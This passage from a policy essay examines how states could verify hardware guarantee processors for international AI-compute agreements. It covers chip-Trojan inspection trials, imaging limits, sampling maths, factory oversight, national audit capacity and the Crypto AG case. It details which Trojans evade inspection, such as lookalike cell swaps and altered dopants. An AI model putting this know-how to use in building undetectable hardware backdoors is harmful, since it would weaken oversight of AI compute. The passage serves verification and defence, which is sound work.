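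Puschner, Kison and colleagues (2023), in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, ran one of the few complete public trials of this kind of inspection. They assumed that the design was trustworthy but the factory or courier was not. Thorben Moos, a team member, had designed chips during his doctorate and had them manufactured in 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm processes. Nobody can add a Trojan to a finished chip, so Moos altered the design files (Ruhr University Bochum, *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*). His colleagues then had to find the differences between the chips and the files without knowing what he had changed or where.

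Each chip differed from the file at ten random positions, for a total of 40 discrepancies among 3.4 million cells. At four of the ten positions, the file listed empty filler where the chip had a working cell, as if an attacker had added the cell. At the other six, the file named a different cell from the one on the chip, as if an attacker had replaced it.

The examiners milled each chip from the back, etched away the remaining silicon with choline hydroxide and photographed the lowest layer, where the cells are. To find added cells, their software looked for vias where the file listed only filler. To find replacements, it compared each cell with a reference picture of the cell named in the file, and where two types looked alike it compared the vias alone. Puschner and colleagues reported these results:

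| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells examined | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area (mm²) | 2.09 | 1.85 | 1.05 | 0.96 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| False alarms, added cells | 0 | 0 | 4 | 17 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms, replaced cells | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
| Microscope time (hours) | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |
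| Computing time (hours) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes, and all three misses were replacements on the 28 nm chip. That chip also produced 360 false alarms, or one cell in 4,000, few enough for a person to check by eye. Dust and debris obscured 161 cells across the four chips. On the 28 nm chip, a single hair can hide a whole row of cells, so they recommend a clean room and a microscope built for imaging chips.

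The work took about 146 hours of microscope time and 14 hours of computing, plus the time to prepare the chips and check the alarms. A good university laboratory could do this. However, the examiners photographed only the layer with the cells, so they would have missed an attacker who left every cell in place and rerouted the wires above. Checking the wires requires delayering the whole stack. Moos also placed his changes at random, whereas an attacker would choose the ones that examiners find hardest to see.

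### Cells that look the same

Dorschel and colleagues reanalyzed the same pictures to find out whether a better microscope would have caught the three replacements that the earlier team missed. They recorded the position of every via and combined 50 examples of each type of cell into a reference, which removes most of the noise. Their software then flagged any cell that fitted another type better than the type named in the file. It found all 24 replacements, including those three. False alarms on the 28 nm chip fell from 343 to 91, but on the 65 nm chip they rose from 6 to more than 5,000 because the software mistook bright specks for vias. Extracting the vias from the 28 nm pictures took a laptop 20 hours, and an analyst needed two to four hours to check the references.

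This improvement came from software alone. But Dorschel and colleagues compared all cells with the same width and different functions, and found pairs whose vias match exactly. There are five such pairs in the 28 nm library and one each in the 90 nm and 40 nm libraries. The closest pair in the 65 nm library scored 0.97 out of 1. Nearly all the closest pairs are logical opposites, such as an inverter and a buffer, which passes a signal on unchanged. The swaps in the Ibex processor used pairs of this kind. Sharper pictures of the same layer would not help much, because the cells have nearly the same shape. Dorschel and colleagues expect cells in newer libraries to be harder to tell apart, although they studied only one library for each process.

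The remedy adds little overhead if the designers apply it before manufacture. Dorschel and colleagues configured the design software not to use the nine types of cell in the five matching 28 nm pairs. The resulting processor was 0.013% larger, its timing was 0.047% worse, and it used 0.022% more power. An attacker could still insert one of the forbidden cells, but it would no longer resemble any cell that belongs in the design. States negotiating over a guarantee processor could write this rule into its specification. Even a state with no microscope would benefit, because the rule makes every other state's inspection more reliable.

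The rule does not stop a factory that changes the silicon in other ways. Factories add small amounts of other elements, called dopants, to make transistors conduct as they should. Changing the dopants can alter what a circuit does without altering its shape. Some microscope techniques can reveal dopants, but applying them evenly across a whole chip is slow and expensive. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) calls detection possible in theory but extremely difficult in practice for large, modern designs. It also cites an estimate that good pictures of the contact layer, just above the transistors, cost 16 times as much as pictures of a metal layer. Dorschel and colleagues limit their own study to swapped cells and concede that against an attacker with no restrictions "no practical defenses are feasible".

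### The newest processes

AI chips are much harder to examine than the chips in these trials. Since about 2012, leading factories have built transistors with a raised fin (FinFETs), and since about 2022 they have been moving to gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate surrounds the channel. In their survey, Karadağ and colleagues found only four papers on FinFET processes and none on gate-all-around. They conclude that "current nodes cannot be properly verified". That judgement rests on published research, and government laboratories may be able to do more than they publish. Karadağ and colleagues also say that most practical work stays inside national security and supply-chain agencies because preparation and imaging equipment costs millions of dollars.

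The published work is moving closer to current chips. In *Full Chip Backside Delayering of 10 nm Node Integrated Circuits*, DiBattista, Chivas and colleagues (2025) describe how to strip an entire 10 nm chip, starting from the back. They grind the silicon down to less than 5 micrometres and use the microscope to locate the differently doped regions. A gas then removes the remaining silicon, and an argon ion beam takes off the wiring one layer at a time. The beam produces ultraviolet light as it reaches each new material, and the team uses this light to judge when to stop. The gas also destroys the fins of the transistors, so examiners see the structures around each transistor but not the transistor itself. Some capacitors wore away more slowly than their surroundings and left remnants of the layer above.

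Imaging time grows quickly as features shrink. Suppose the finest layers need one pixel per nanometre and the microscope spends two microseconds on each pixel. A square millimetre then has a trillion pixels and takes 23 days to image. One layer of an 800 mm² chip, about the size of a large AI processor, would take 50 years, while a 2 mm² guarantee processor would take about six weeks. Designers could shorten the imaging time by using an older manufacturing process for the guarantee processor.

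Examiners could also divide the work. Baker and colleagues suggest stripping a separate copy of the chip down to each layer and imaging all the copies at once, or using microscopes with many beams. Extra microscopes and chips make the work faster but no cheaper. Examiners could also scan only the security circuits, which saves money but leaves the rest of the chip unexamined.

X-rays pass through a chip, so they could in principle remove the need to delayer it. Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* reports that in 2024 a Swiss team imaged part of a commercial chip in three dimensions at a resolution of 4 nm. The team had to cut out a sample less than 5 micrometres across with an ion beam, and needed a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces very bright X-rays. A related method can image a flat chip without cutting out a piece, and has reached a resolution of 18.9 nm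 on a chip made with a 16 nm process. In a later paper, *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (2025), the Swiss team promises faster data collection and cites the imaging of intact chips as an advantage of X-rays over electron microscopes.

Speed is still the main obstacle. The Swiss team recorded about 14,000 resolution elements a second. If each element is a cube 4 nm wide, a cubic micrometre takes about 19 minutes to image. At that rate, a square millimetre of circuitry 3.3 micrometres thick would take more than a century.

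Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*, imaged part of a 130 nm chip without a synchrotron. At NIST, they fitted a commercial X-ray detector to a modified electron microscope and imaged about 1,200 cubic micrometres in just over ten hours, compared with about 240 hours with their previous detector. They estimate that they could have made comparable images in under two hours. At that faster rate, the same square millimetre would take nearly eight months. The resolution was 75 to 80 nm, far too coarse for an AI chip, and the team still had to grind the sample down to six layers of circuitry. For now, a state that wants to compare a whole chip with its layout has to destroy the chip.

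### How many chips to examine

Because examination destroys the chip and takes weeks, examiners can look at only a few. Suppose a batch contains n bad chips and inspectors test each chip with probability p. They miss any one bad chip with probability 1 − p and all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of testing at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, suggest testing one finished device in 1,000. (Their footnote gives the same formula but mislabels it as the chance that inspectors sample no bad chips.)

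They also suggest saving money by fully imaging only some of the sampled devices. A Trojan that waits for a rare trigger would pass the other tests, so the chance of finding one depends on how many devices inspectors image. The last column below assumes that they image one in ten sampled devices.

| Bad chips | Chance of sampling one at 1 in 1,000 | Chance of imaging one at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
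| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 26% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

The number of chips an attacker must compromise depends on its goal. A state that wants to train a forbidden model in secret has to compromise many devices, so sampling has a good chance of exposing it. But Aarne and Petrie note that stealing a powerful model may take only one compromised device. If inspectors tested one device in 1,000, they would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of catching it.

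A state buying devices for its own data centres can work out its chance of including a bad chip from the number it can afford to image. If a fraction f of the chips are bad and the state images k of them, that chance is 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ. If 1% are bad, imaging three chips gives a 3% chance, and a 95% chance requires imaging 299, which is too many for a small buyer. A state that bought 1,000 devices, ten of them bad, would have to image, and so destroy, about 260 to be 95% sure of including a bad one.

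An attacker could make such a low percentage of the chips bad at little extra cost. A factory prints chips using masks, which are stencils that carry the circuit pattern, and each exposure prints many copies of a small chip. Someone who altered one in every 100 copies on the masks would make 1% of the chips bad without paying for a second set of masks.

These figures assume that examiners recognise every Trojan they photograph. If they recognise each one with probability d, the chance of catching the attacker is 1 − (1 − fd)ᵏ. Puschner and colleagues found three of the six replaced cells on their 28 nm chip, which suggests a d of 0.5, although with so few cases the true rate could be between about 12% and 88%. If f is 1% and d is 0.5, imaging 299 chips gives a 78% chance of catching the attacker instead of 95%, and examiners would have to image 598 chips to get back to 95%.

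Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that each miss is independent, as when a speck of dust hides the Trojan on one chip. If the attacker has replaced cells with others that look identical, d is zero and examiners will miss the Trojan in every chip they image. If a state thinks there is an even chance that its method cannot detect the Trojan at all, no number of samples can raise its chance of catching the attacker above 50%.

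If someone adds a Trojan to the layout file before the factory makes the masks, every chip contains it, so f is 1 and the formula reduces to 1 − (1 − d)ᵏ. One sample is then enough if the examiners read it correctly, and a few more guard against dust and damage. If d is 0.5 and misses are independent, examining three chips gives an 88% chance of finding the Trojan. A state with a small budget should therefore spend it on examining two or three chips thoroughly, including the wiring. It can hope to find a Trojan that is in every chip, but it would have to image hundreds of chips to find one that is in only a few.

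### Watching the factory

States can watch the factory make the chips instead of taking finished chips apart. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the inspection and continuous monitoring of chip factories as highly feasible within a year. The rating covers inspectors, cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits, which can establish how many chips a factory makes and where they go. But observers cannot see a swapped cell by watching a production line. To prevent Trojans, they have to guard the files, the masks, the finished chips and the people who handle them. They also have to be present while the chips are made, so this method cannot check chips that already exist.

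The layout file needs protection first, because one change to it affects every chip. Dorschel and colleagues recommend that designers authenticate the file when they submit it, and that the factory restrict access and log every change. An observer can check the file on arrival by comparing its hash with that of the layout examiners approved, which any competent software engineer can do. But the factory then adjusts the shapes to compensate for optical distortion before it makes the masks, after which the hashes no longer match. To follow the design further, the observing state needs an engineer who understands mask preparation.

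Aarne and Petrie also propose locking the production equipment where possible, so that it makes only the agreed design unless a representative of an international body authorises another. This requires the equipment makers to cooperate and someone who can tell whether the lock works. The factory would also have cameras, strict access controls and background checks on staff, with perhaps one observer from each major bloc on site at all times. Keeping one post filled for all 168 hours of the week takes about five people, allowing for leave. The observers need to know enough about chip manufacture to notice an unusual step, and the host country has to let them in. A state outside the major blocs might have no observer of its own.

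Independent testing requires more equipment. In Aarne and Petrie's plan, someone other than the manufacturer tests every guarantee processor, ideally an international body, several states or both. Each participating state needs test machines, engineers to run them and a set of tests it has written or at least reviewed. Electrical tests cost much less than imaging and leave the chip intact. They can catch a crude Trojan, such as one that disables a permission check, but they will miss one with a sufficiently rare trigger. Building a Trojan detector into the chip does not solve the problem, because the factory could alter the detector too.

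Random routing, which costs very little, sends chips from each production line to test centres chosen by lot and gives customers a random mix of devices, so an attacker cannot steer a bad batch to a friendly tester or a chosen victim. The states have to agree on a lottery that nobody can rig. In one standard method, each state picks a secret number and publishes its hash. Once all the hashes are public, the states reveal their numbers and add them together to seed the draw. As long as one state chose its number at random and kept it secret until the reveal, the others could not have steered the total. A state can spoil the draw by refusing to reveal its number, so the rules should treat a refusal as a breach. Taking part requires a laptop and a little cryptography, and someone has to check that the shipments follow the draw.

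Tamper-evident packaging protects the chips as they move between the factory, the test centres and the customer. The receiving state needs staff who know what an intact seal looks like, a secure record of serial numbers and a rule for rejecting doubtful shipments. Customs officers already do similar work. An intact seal shows only that nobody opened the package in transit, so confidence in the chips still depends on the checks at the factory that packed them.

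Aarne and Petrie would publish these procedures and pay people, including intelligence agencies, to attack them. They argue that production would probably not be the weakest link, because an attacker would have to compromise several machines while observers watched, plant the Trojan in particular batches, rig the routing, control a test centre and then hope that the final samples didn't reveal it. This argument is fairly convincing if the attacker wants to slip in a limited number of bad chips, but weaker if the Trojan is in every chip. Every customer then receives the same altered chip, so the attacker doesn't need to rig the routing or open a package. Guarding the layout and the masks may prevent this, but if it fails, someone has to find the Trojan by testing or imaging.

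Random routing, however, makes imaging far more useful to a small state. Suppose an attacker wants half of one country's devices to contain a Trojan. If the attacker can choose where devices go, it can send the compromised ones to that country and only clean ones elsewhere, so inspections in other countries find nothing. If devices go out at random, the attacker has to compromise about half of all devices. Any state that images three chips then has an 88% chance of including a compromised one, and a state that images five has a 97% chance, although the examiners still have to recognise the Trojan.

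## Working out what a given state can check for itself

To image three randomly routed chips, a state needs a suitable laboratory, several weeks of microscope time per chip and the factory's layout files. Some states with a laboratory could not get the files, and some that could get the files have nobody who can read them. A state has to go through the seven claims behind a signed report one at a time to find out how much it can check on its own.

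### Taking stock

For each claim, the government lists the people, equipment and access rights the check requires, how long it takes and how often it must be repeated. The table gives rough planning estimates for a flexHEG whose firmware changes every three months.

| Claim | People | Equipment | Access | Time and repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The specification matches the agreement | Negotiators, engineers who can read formal statements | None | Drafts and negotiating record | Weeks, at each amendment |
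| 2. Design and source code hold no backdoor | Chip designers, firmware engineers, a cryptographer | Servers, development boards | Source files, designers' reasons | Months at first, then weeks for each update |
| 3. The binary comes from the source | One software engineer | A few computers | Exact build tools | Days, for each update |
| 4. The silicon matches the design | Sample preparers, microscope operators, chip designers | Electron microscope, ion beam, clean room | Factory layout, randomly drawn chips | A month to several years per chip, for each production run |
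| 5. The guarantee processor governs the AI chip | Circuit-board and interface engineers | Electronics bench, probes | AI chip maker's interface documents | Weeks to months, for each new AI chip |
| 6. Nobody abuses keys or updates | Cryptographers, procedural auditors | A secure computer | A seat wherever parties create keys or approve updates | Days, for each event |
| 7. Nobody has opened the enclosure | Hardware attack specialists, field inspectors | Lasers, probes, X-ray machine | Devices to break, casing drawings, entry to data centres | Months for a new casing, then regular visits |

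The government then marks each check as done at home, done with help, or out of reach. A check is done at home if the state's own staff, or domestic firms it can instruct, can carry out all of it as often as the agreement requires. It is done with help if an outsider has to supply something, such as microscope time or a set of drawings, but the state has people who can direct the work and judge the result. If the state lacks such people, the check is out of reach and the state has to rely on someone else's conclusion.

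The inventory should also record what the state lacks, because different gaps need different remedies. A state can buy a microscope, but training a chip designer takes years. Access may cost almost nothing, but only the factory, the AI chip's maker or the other parties to the agreement can grant it. The state has the most influence over all of them before it signs, so it needs the inventory by then.

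A government can assess its ability to examine chips against *Minimum ITSEF Requirements for Security Evaluations of Smart Cards and Similar Devices* (2023), from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. The document covers laboratories that test secure chips under the EU's certification scheme. Evaluators must understand semiconductor physics and the layout of standard cells, read circuit diagrams and source code, and know how to strip metal layers from a chip. They must also be able to extract secrets by measuring a chip's power use and to disturb its calculations with a laser. The laboratory must own most of its tools, but evaluators can rely on trained operators for the most specialised ones if they know enough to give meaningful instructions. A state could likewise use a university's ion beam, provided that someone on its own side knows what to look for.

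A trial is better evidence of a team's ability than a list of its staff. Before a ministry records a check as one its own team can do, someone outside the team can plant known flaws in a test device or its firmware, as Moos did with the layouts in Bochum, and count how many the team finds. Each new device needs a new trial, because a team that inspects a 28 nm chip well may fail with a newer one.

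### India's shortage of test capacity

A state can have the skills for a check and still be unable to do it often enough. India seems to have had this problem with surveillance cameras. The Japan Times reported that the government was worried about Chinese surveillance technology and required camera makers to submit hardware, software and source code to government laboratories. The IT ministry's testing directorate, STQC, had issued its *Procedure for CCTV Testing Evaluation and Certification* on 21 May 2024.

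On 3 April 2025, executives from 17 companies, including Hanwha, Xiaomi and Motorola, asked the government to postpone the rules, saying the laboratories could not handle the work, according to SOFX's *India's New Surveillance Tech Rules Spark Global Backlash from CCTV Manufacturers*. Reuters' *India's alarm over Chinese spying rocks the surveillance industry*, which draws on minutes and emails, reports that the makers also blamed slow factory inspections and official scrutiny of their source code. The government refused the postponement. The companies wanted a delay, so they had reason to exaggerate the shortage, but ten months was not long to prepare laboratories for an entire industry's products.

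Krishnan (2026) writes that from 1 April 2026, every connected camera sold in India has to meet STQC's standard, and Chinese companies may not sell such cameras there. The ban followed allegations in March that Pakistani intelligence had used cheap Chinese cameras to spy in northern India. A state needs no laboratory to enforce a ban by nationality, but a state that buys AI chips could hardly impose one, because so few companies make the chips.

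Guarantee processors would strain laboratories less in one respect, because there would be a handful of designs to review rather than a whole market of cameras. But the deadlines could be harder to meet. If the AI chip stops working without its quarterly update, a state whose review takes four months must either run firmware it has not finished checking or shut down its data centre. A state that can review only one version a year would face this choice four times a year. States in either position should negotiate a longer update interval or keep enough reviewers to finish within the existing one.

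### Where the certifiers and laboratories are

The best public figures on the capacity to evaluate secure hardware come from the Common Criteria, an international standard for testing the security of IT products. A licensed laboratory examines the product, and a national body issues the certificate. According to the Common Criteria portal, 36 states have agreed to recognise these certificates. Eighteen can issue them: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Malaysia, the Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Turkey and the United States. The other eighteen only accept them, including Austria, Ethiopia, Israel, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. China and Russia, which have their own certification systems, belong to neither group.

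The right to issue Common Criteria certificates is a poor guide to a state's technical ability. Britain gave it up in October 2019 because the National Cyber Security Centre no longer thought running a certification scheme was a good use of its resources, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. New Zealand gave it up in 2021. Israel accepts certificates but does not issue them, although it has a large chip-design industry. Poland and Qatar gained the right in early 2023, but Common Criteria's *Licensed Laboratories* lists no laboratory under Poland's scheme, and the four under Qatar's are in Germany, Italy and Turkey. Licensed laboratories operate in 18 countries, but these are not exactly the 18 that issue certificates, because Austria and Hungary have laboratories licensed under the German and Italian schemes.

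Certificates also differ in depth. The standard has seven evaluation assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7, and the higher ones require more design evidence and resistance to stronger attacks. jtsec's *CC Statistics 2024*, compiled by a Spanish laboratory, counts 382 products certified that year:

| Issuing state | All certificates | EAL4 or higher | EAL6 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 74 | 72 | 15 |
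| United States | 73 | 0 | 0 |
| Netherlands | 69 | 62 | 18 |
| Germany | 43 | 37 | 17 |
| Canada | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Ten others | 90 | 15 | 0 |
| Total | 382 | 186 | 50 |

France, the Netherlands and Germany issued 92% of the certificates at EAL4 or higher and all of those at EAL6 or higher. India, Singapore and Turkey were entitled to issue certificates but issued none that year. The figures for the United States are zero because it certifies products against a standard list of requirements for each product type, without assigning a level. Its chip companies and intelligence agencies have far more expertise than its certificates suggest. The figures therefore show that some states certainly have the capacity, but not that any other state lacks it.

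Smart-card chips and hardened security boxes are the commercial products most similar to a guarantee processor and its enclosure. ANSSI's *International Agreements*, an undated page from the French cybersecurity agency, lists five European states whose certifiers qualify for smart cards and similar devices: France, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and Britain, which has since stopped certifying. In Germany, two private laboratories, SRC and TÜViT, received official approval in April 2025 to test both chips and boxes at the highest of the EU's three assurance levels. BSI's *List of notified conformity assessment bodies (CABs)*, from the German cybersecurity agency, includes a third laboratory at that level, atsec, but it isn't approved for either kind of hardware. Even a country as technically strong as Germany therefore has only two laboratories approved for the kind of work needed to test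 a flexHEG's casing.

The same few companies work for many governments. TÜViT is listed under the German, Dutch, Japanese and Qatari schemes, and the Dutch certifier TrustCB licenses it for the EU's highest level. SGS Brightsight in the Netherlands evaluated 81 of the 382 products that jtsec counted (21%), and the three busiest laboratory groups evaluated 43%. Brightsight belongs to a Swiss group, and Riscure, a laboratory in Delft, belongs to the American company Keysight. States own some laboratories, including CEA-Leti in France, TÜBİTAK's laboratory in Turkey and three of the four in India.

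Before a ministry counts a laboratory on its territory as its own, it needs to ask who owns the laboratory, whether the law lets the government direct its work, and whether the device's manufacturer is a client. The manufacturer normally pays for a Common Criteria evaluation.

### Who can take a modern chip apart

Certified laboratories know how to open and attack a chip, but they usually test whether an attacker could extract its secrets. Finding a hardware Trojan requires comparing every cell and wire with the layout, which is a different and much longer job.

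More institutions can open advanced chips than can check them completely. Companies that run leading factories have failure-analysis laboratories, which take apart their own chips to find out why they failed. Commercial teardown firms, such as TechInsights in Canada, examine competitors' newest products. Both usually look only at selected areas, because investigating a single defect or a disputed patent rarely requires more. Ruhr University Bochum has publicly shown that it can compare the whole cell layer of a 28 nm chip. DiBattista and colleagues have delayered entire 10 nm chips, which are closer to current technology, but removing the layers is only the first stage of the comparison. Intelligence agencies' capabilities are mostly secret.

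A state's mark for silicon can depend on whether the chip was made on an old or a new process. The Bochum team needed 36 hours of microscope time to image the cell layer of a 0.96 mm² chip made at 28 nm. At that rate, one layer of a 2 mm² guarantee processor would take 75 hours and ten layers 750 hours, assuming the wiring takes as long as the cells. A university that could spare 1,500 hours a year could examine two such chips. If the same device were made on a leading process, each of the finest layers would take about 1,100 hours to image, and four of them about 4,400 hours. The university would need about three years for one chip, even if it knew how to prepare the chip and read the images.

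### What Crypto AG's customers could detect

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to more than a hundred governments, including India, Pakistan and Iran. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company. The BND left in the 1990s, and the CIA kept it until 2018. Greg Miller described the operation in The Washington Post in February 2020, drawing on a classified CIA history.

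A cipher machine of this type mixes each message with a long stream of characters that appears random, and the recipient's machine generates the same stream from the same key. In the rigged machines, the stream had hidden regularities that let American codebreakers recover messages much faster than a sound design would have allowed. The rigged machines contained no transmitter and did not send out their keys.

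Customers had these machines in their own buildings for decades. They could open them, confirm that messages arrived correctly and that changing the key changed the output, and run standard statistical tests on that output. The rigged machines passed because their designers had made sure the usual tests would not reveal the weakness, and had also tried to make any flaw a customer found look like an ordinary mistake.

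Someone with the right training could still detect the weakness. In the late 1970s, the company hired an electrical engineer, Mengia Caflisch, who knew nothing about the secret owners. She and a colleague, Jürg Spörndli, studied the inner workings of one model and concluded that they could break it by comparing just 100 characters of enciphered text with the original message. A government with two such people and a full description of the algorithm might have reached the same conclusion, but most customers had bought from a specialist firm because they had no such people.

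Some customers became suspicious. Argentina complained after the Falklands War in 1982. The company sent an expert, who blamed an old voice scrambler and assured the Argentines that their main cipher machine was unbreakable. Argentina kept buying from the company. Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen in 1992 and held him for nine months, but he knew nothing about the CIA's role. Neither government could confirm its suspicion by technical means.

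Engineering skill would not have helped Crypto AG's customers discover who owned the company, because a law firm in Liechtenstein had hidden the owners behind shell companies. But Crypto AG made secure machines for some friendly governments and rigged ones for others, so a customer who compared its machine with a friendly government's might have noticed that the algorithms differed. This comparison would be easy with governance hardware, since two states can compare firmware hashes in minutes. It would not expose a flaw that every buyer had received.

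An open design would have removed one of the customers' disadvantages, because academic cryptographers anywhere could have studied the algorithm. A customer government would still have needed someone who could tell sound criticisms from mistaken ones and confirm that the machine in its embassy used the algorithm the academics had studied.

### Whether only a few states can audit

Optimistic assessments of verification often don't address what a given state can check for itself. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states could verify rules on data-centre computing within a few years if they made a serious effort. They make four deliberately pessimistic assumptions, about dispersed training, rapid algorithmic progress, the use of AI by militaries and intelligence agencies, and treaties that cover those secret uses, but none concerns a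 state that cannot inspect the verification hardware. If only a few states could audit any part of that hardware, the conclusion would apply mainly to them.

More than a few states can audit claims 1 and 3. Any government with good lawyers and a few engineers can test a draft specification on awkward cases, and one competent software engineer can rebuild a binary. Reviewing firmware takes rarer skills, but the 18 countries with licensed laboratories include Malaysia, Turkey and Hungary, and many other countries have security firms or university groups that could do at least part of the work. AI models can also help read the source code, but a foreign model might overlook a flaw that its developer wanted to keep.

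Silicon made on older processes falls somewhere in between, since a well-equipped university could examine it. The premise holds for chips made on the newest processes. Nobody has published a complete comparison of such a chip with its layout, and the organisations that might be able to do one are mostly chip companies and intelligence agencies in a few countries. The group that can test the enclosure against a state attacker is also small, judging by how few laboratories Europe has approved for this kind of hardware.

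Checking claims 5 and 6 depends more on permission than on skill. Many electronics engineers could work out whether all traffic to the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor if its maker gave them the interface documents. Many cryptographers could watch the parties generate a signing key if they were allowed in the room. An agreement granting this access could quickly widen the group of auditors without anyone having to build a laboratory.

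### Three invented states

Suppose three states join an agreement that uses a 2 mm² guarantee processor made at 28 nm, with a published design and quarterly updates. The first, a chip power, has the factory, the company that designs the AI chip and several hundred specialists. A mid-sized state has strong universities, eight suitable firmware and chip engineers, and 1,500 hours a year on a university microscope. A small state has some capable diplomats and three software engineers, but no hardware laboratory. Their inventories might look like this:

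| Claim | Chip power | Mid-sized state | Small state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Specification | At home | At home | At home |
| 2. Design and source code | At home | At home | With help |
| 3. Binary | At home | At home | At home |
| 4. Silicon | At home | At home | Out of reach |
| 5. Control of the AI chip | At home | With help | Out of reach |
| 6. Keys and updates | With help | With help | With help |
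| 7. Enclosure | At home | With help | Out of reach |

The chip power needs help with the keys because other states hold some of them. The mid-sized state can image two guarantee processors a year, but it lacks the AI chip's interface documents and a laboratory for attacking the casing. The small state's engineers can check a proof about the firmware that someone else supplies, but they cannot review the whole design.

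If a state starts with 90% confidence in each of the seven claims, and the claims are independent, its confidence that all seven hold is 0.9⁷, or 48%, before any checks. A check at home raises confidence in a claim to 99%, but only to 95% for silicon, because imaging a few chips can miss altered dopants and Trojans present in only some chips. With only its own checks, the small state reaches 0.99² × 0.9⁵, or 58%, the mid-sized state 0.99³ × 0.95 × 0.9³, or 67%, and the chip power 0.99⁵ × 0.95 × 0.9, or 81%.

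The starting values are invented, so only the comparisons matter. Raising confidence in one claim from p to q multiplies the total by q/p, which makes the least certain claim the best one to work on. If the mid-sized state improved its microscopy until it was 99% sure of the silicon, its total would rise from 67% to 70%. Negotiating access that raised claims 5 and 6 to 99% would instead raise its total to 81%, as high as the chip power's. The small state could go from 58% to 64% by having one competent observer present when the parties create keys and approve updates.

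The result also depends on the device. If the guarantee processor came from a leading-edge factory, the mid-sized state could no longer examine the silicon at home, and its total would fall to 64% even with the same people and equipment.

### Choosing what to be good at

A state with moderate technical capacity could try to build every missing capability or concentrate on a few. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) recommends a selective approach, called "modular sovereignty", for AI in general. No middle power can match the United States or China in every part of the AI industry, from chips to applications. Middle powers should therefore pool whatever requires scale and keep enough capacity of their own to have alternatives and some bargaining power.

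The argument only partly applies to audits. A country with excellent robotics can use that strength to bargain for chips, but an excellent firmware review does not make up for a Trojan in the silicon, because one false claim makes the whole report unreliable. Even in industry, strength in one area does not fix weaknesses in others. Brookings gives the example of Noetra, a Japanese project that draws on the country's expertise in robotics and manufacturing but plans to run on about 27,500 NVIDIA GPUs, which leaves it exposed to decisions in Washington.

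Self-sufficiency is a worse guide, however, because no state can achieve it. In the example above, even the chip power cannot check the keys alone. Real chip powers depend on each other for lithography machines, memory and fabrication. A mid-sized state that spent its whole budget on examining leading-edge silicon would be trying to catch up with the organisations that make it, with nothing left for the quarterly firmware reviews it could do well.

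A state can sensibly decide which checks to do itself by how often they recur. Specification changes, firmware reviews, rebuilt binaries and attestation tests recur often, need little equipment and have deadlines that a foreign auditor might miss, so the state should do as many of these as it can at home. Silicon tests are needed once per production run and enclosure tests once per new casing. Both require expensive laboratories, so they are better candidates for sharing. The state still needs a few people with practical experience of such tests, because without them it could not do the tests even with help.

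European governments already divide the work this way. Cyprus and Sweden have decided to limit their authorities to supervision under the new EU scheme and not to run their own certification bodies, according to ENISA's *Voices of EU Cybersecurity Certification* (2025). Cyprus was new to the field and had help from France and Germany. Sweden expects its existing certification experts to be valuable as supervisors. Supervision also takes staff, with about 20 people employed at Germany's supervising authority, and ENISA warns that the certification market already has too few people with the right skills.

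Britain stopped issuing Common Criteria certificates in 2019 but kept its arrangement with the Huawei evaluation centre. It had decided that knowing one supplier's products well was more useful to it than certifying products in general. A mid-sized state with a dozen good engineers could likewise have them concentrate on understanding a guarantee processor.

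## Choosing hardware that more states can check

Before signing an agreement, states can also choose hardware that takes less work to check. This helps every party that has to check it, whereas a new laboratory mainly helps the state that builds it. But each design choice suits some states better than others, and most add costs or new ways to fail.

### A separate device beside the AI chip

Petrie and Aarne see security advantages in building the governance functions into the AI chip itself. Attackers find it hard to alter signals that stay inside one chip, and a supplier would struggle to divert AI chips before they get a guarantee processor, because the same mask prints both. But if the functions are spread throughout the chip, outsiders will have trouble auditing them, and engineers will have to redo much of the work for other types of chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest giving the guarantee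 processor its own block on the AI chip and publishing that block's design.

Publishing the design would help people who read designs more than people who examine silicon, because the block would be made on the AI chip's leading-edge process and very few organisations could compare it with the published files. A separate guarantee processor can use an older process, which helps mid-sized states most because a good university laboratory can image a 28 nm chip. The Bochum examiners were more accurate at 65 nm, an even older process, but took longer per cell because the same circuit takes up more area. A small state with no laboratory gains indirectly, because it has more laboratories to turn to.

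A processor outside the AI chip has access only to the data that crosses the chip's boundary and whatever internal state the chip exposes. Parts that technicians add later may have access to less. A card in a spare PCIe slot, the standard socket for add-on hardware, could request the contents of the AI chip's memory, but Petrie and Aarne warn that the reply passes through several other components, which a skilled operator might rig to return false data. Baker and colleagues think that features inside AI chips could eventually give the smallest margins of error, while external devices may be the best way to make existing chips verifiable. They say that confirming from the traffic between AI chips that a cluster ran only the work its owner declared is still an unsolved problem.

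### A processor from the 1970s

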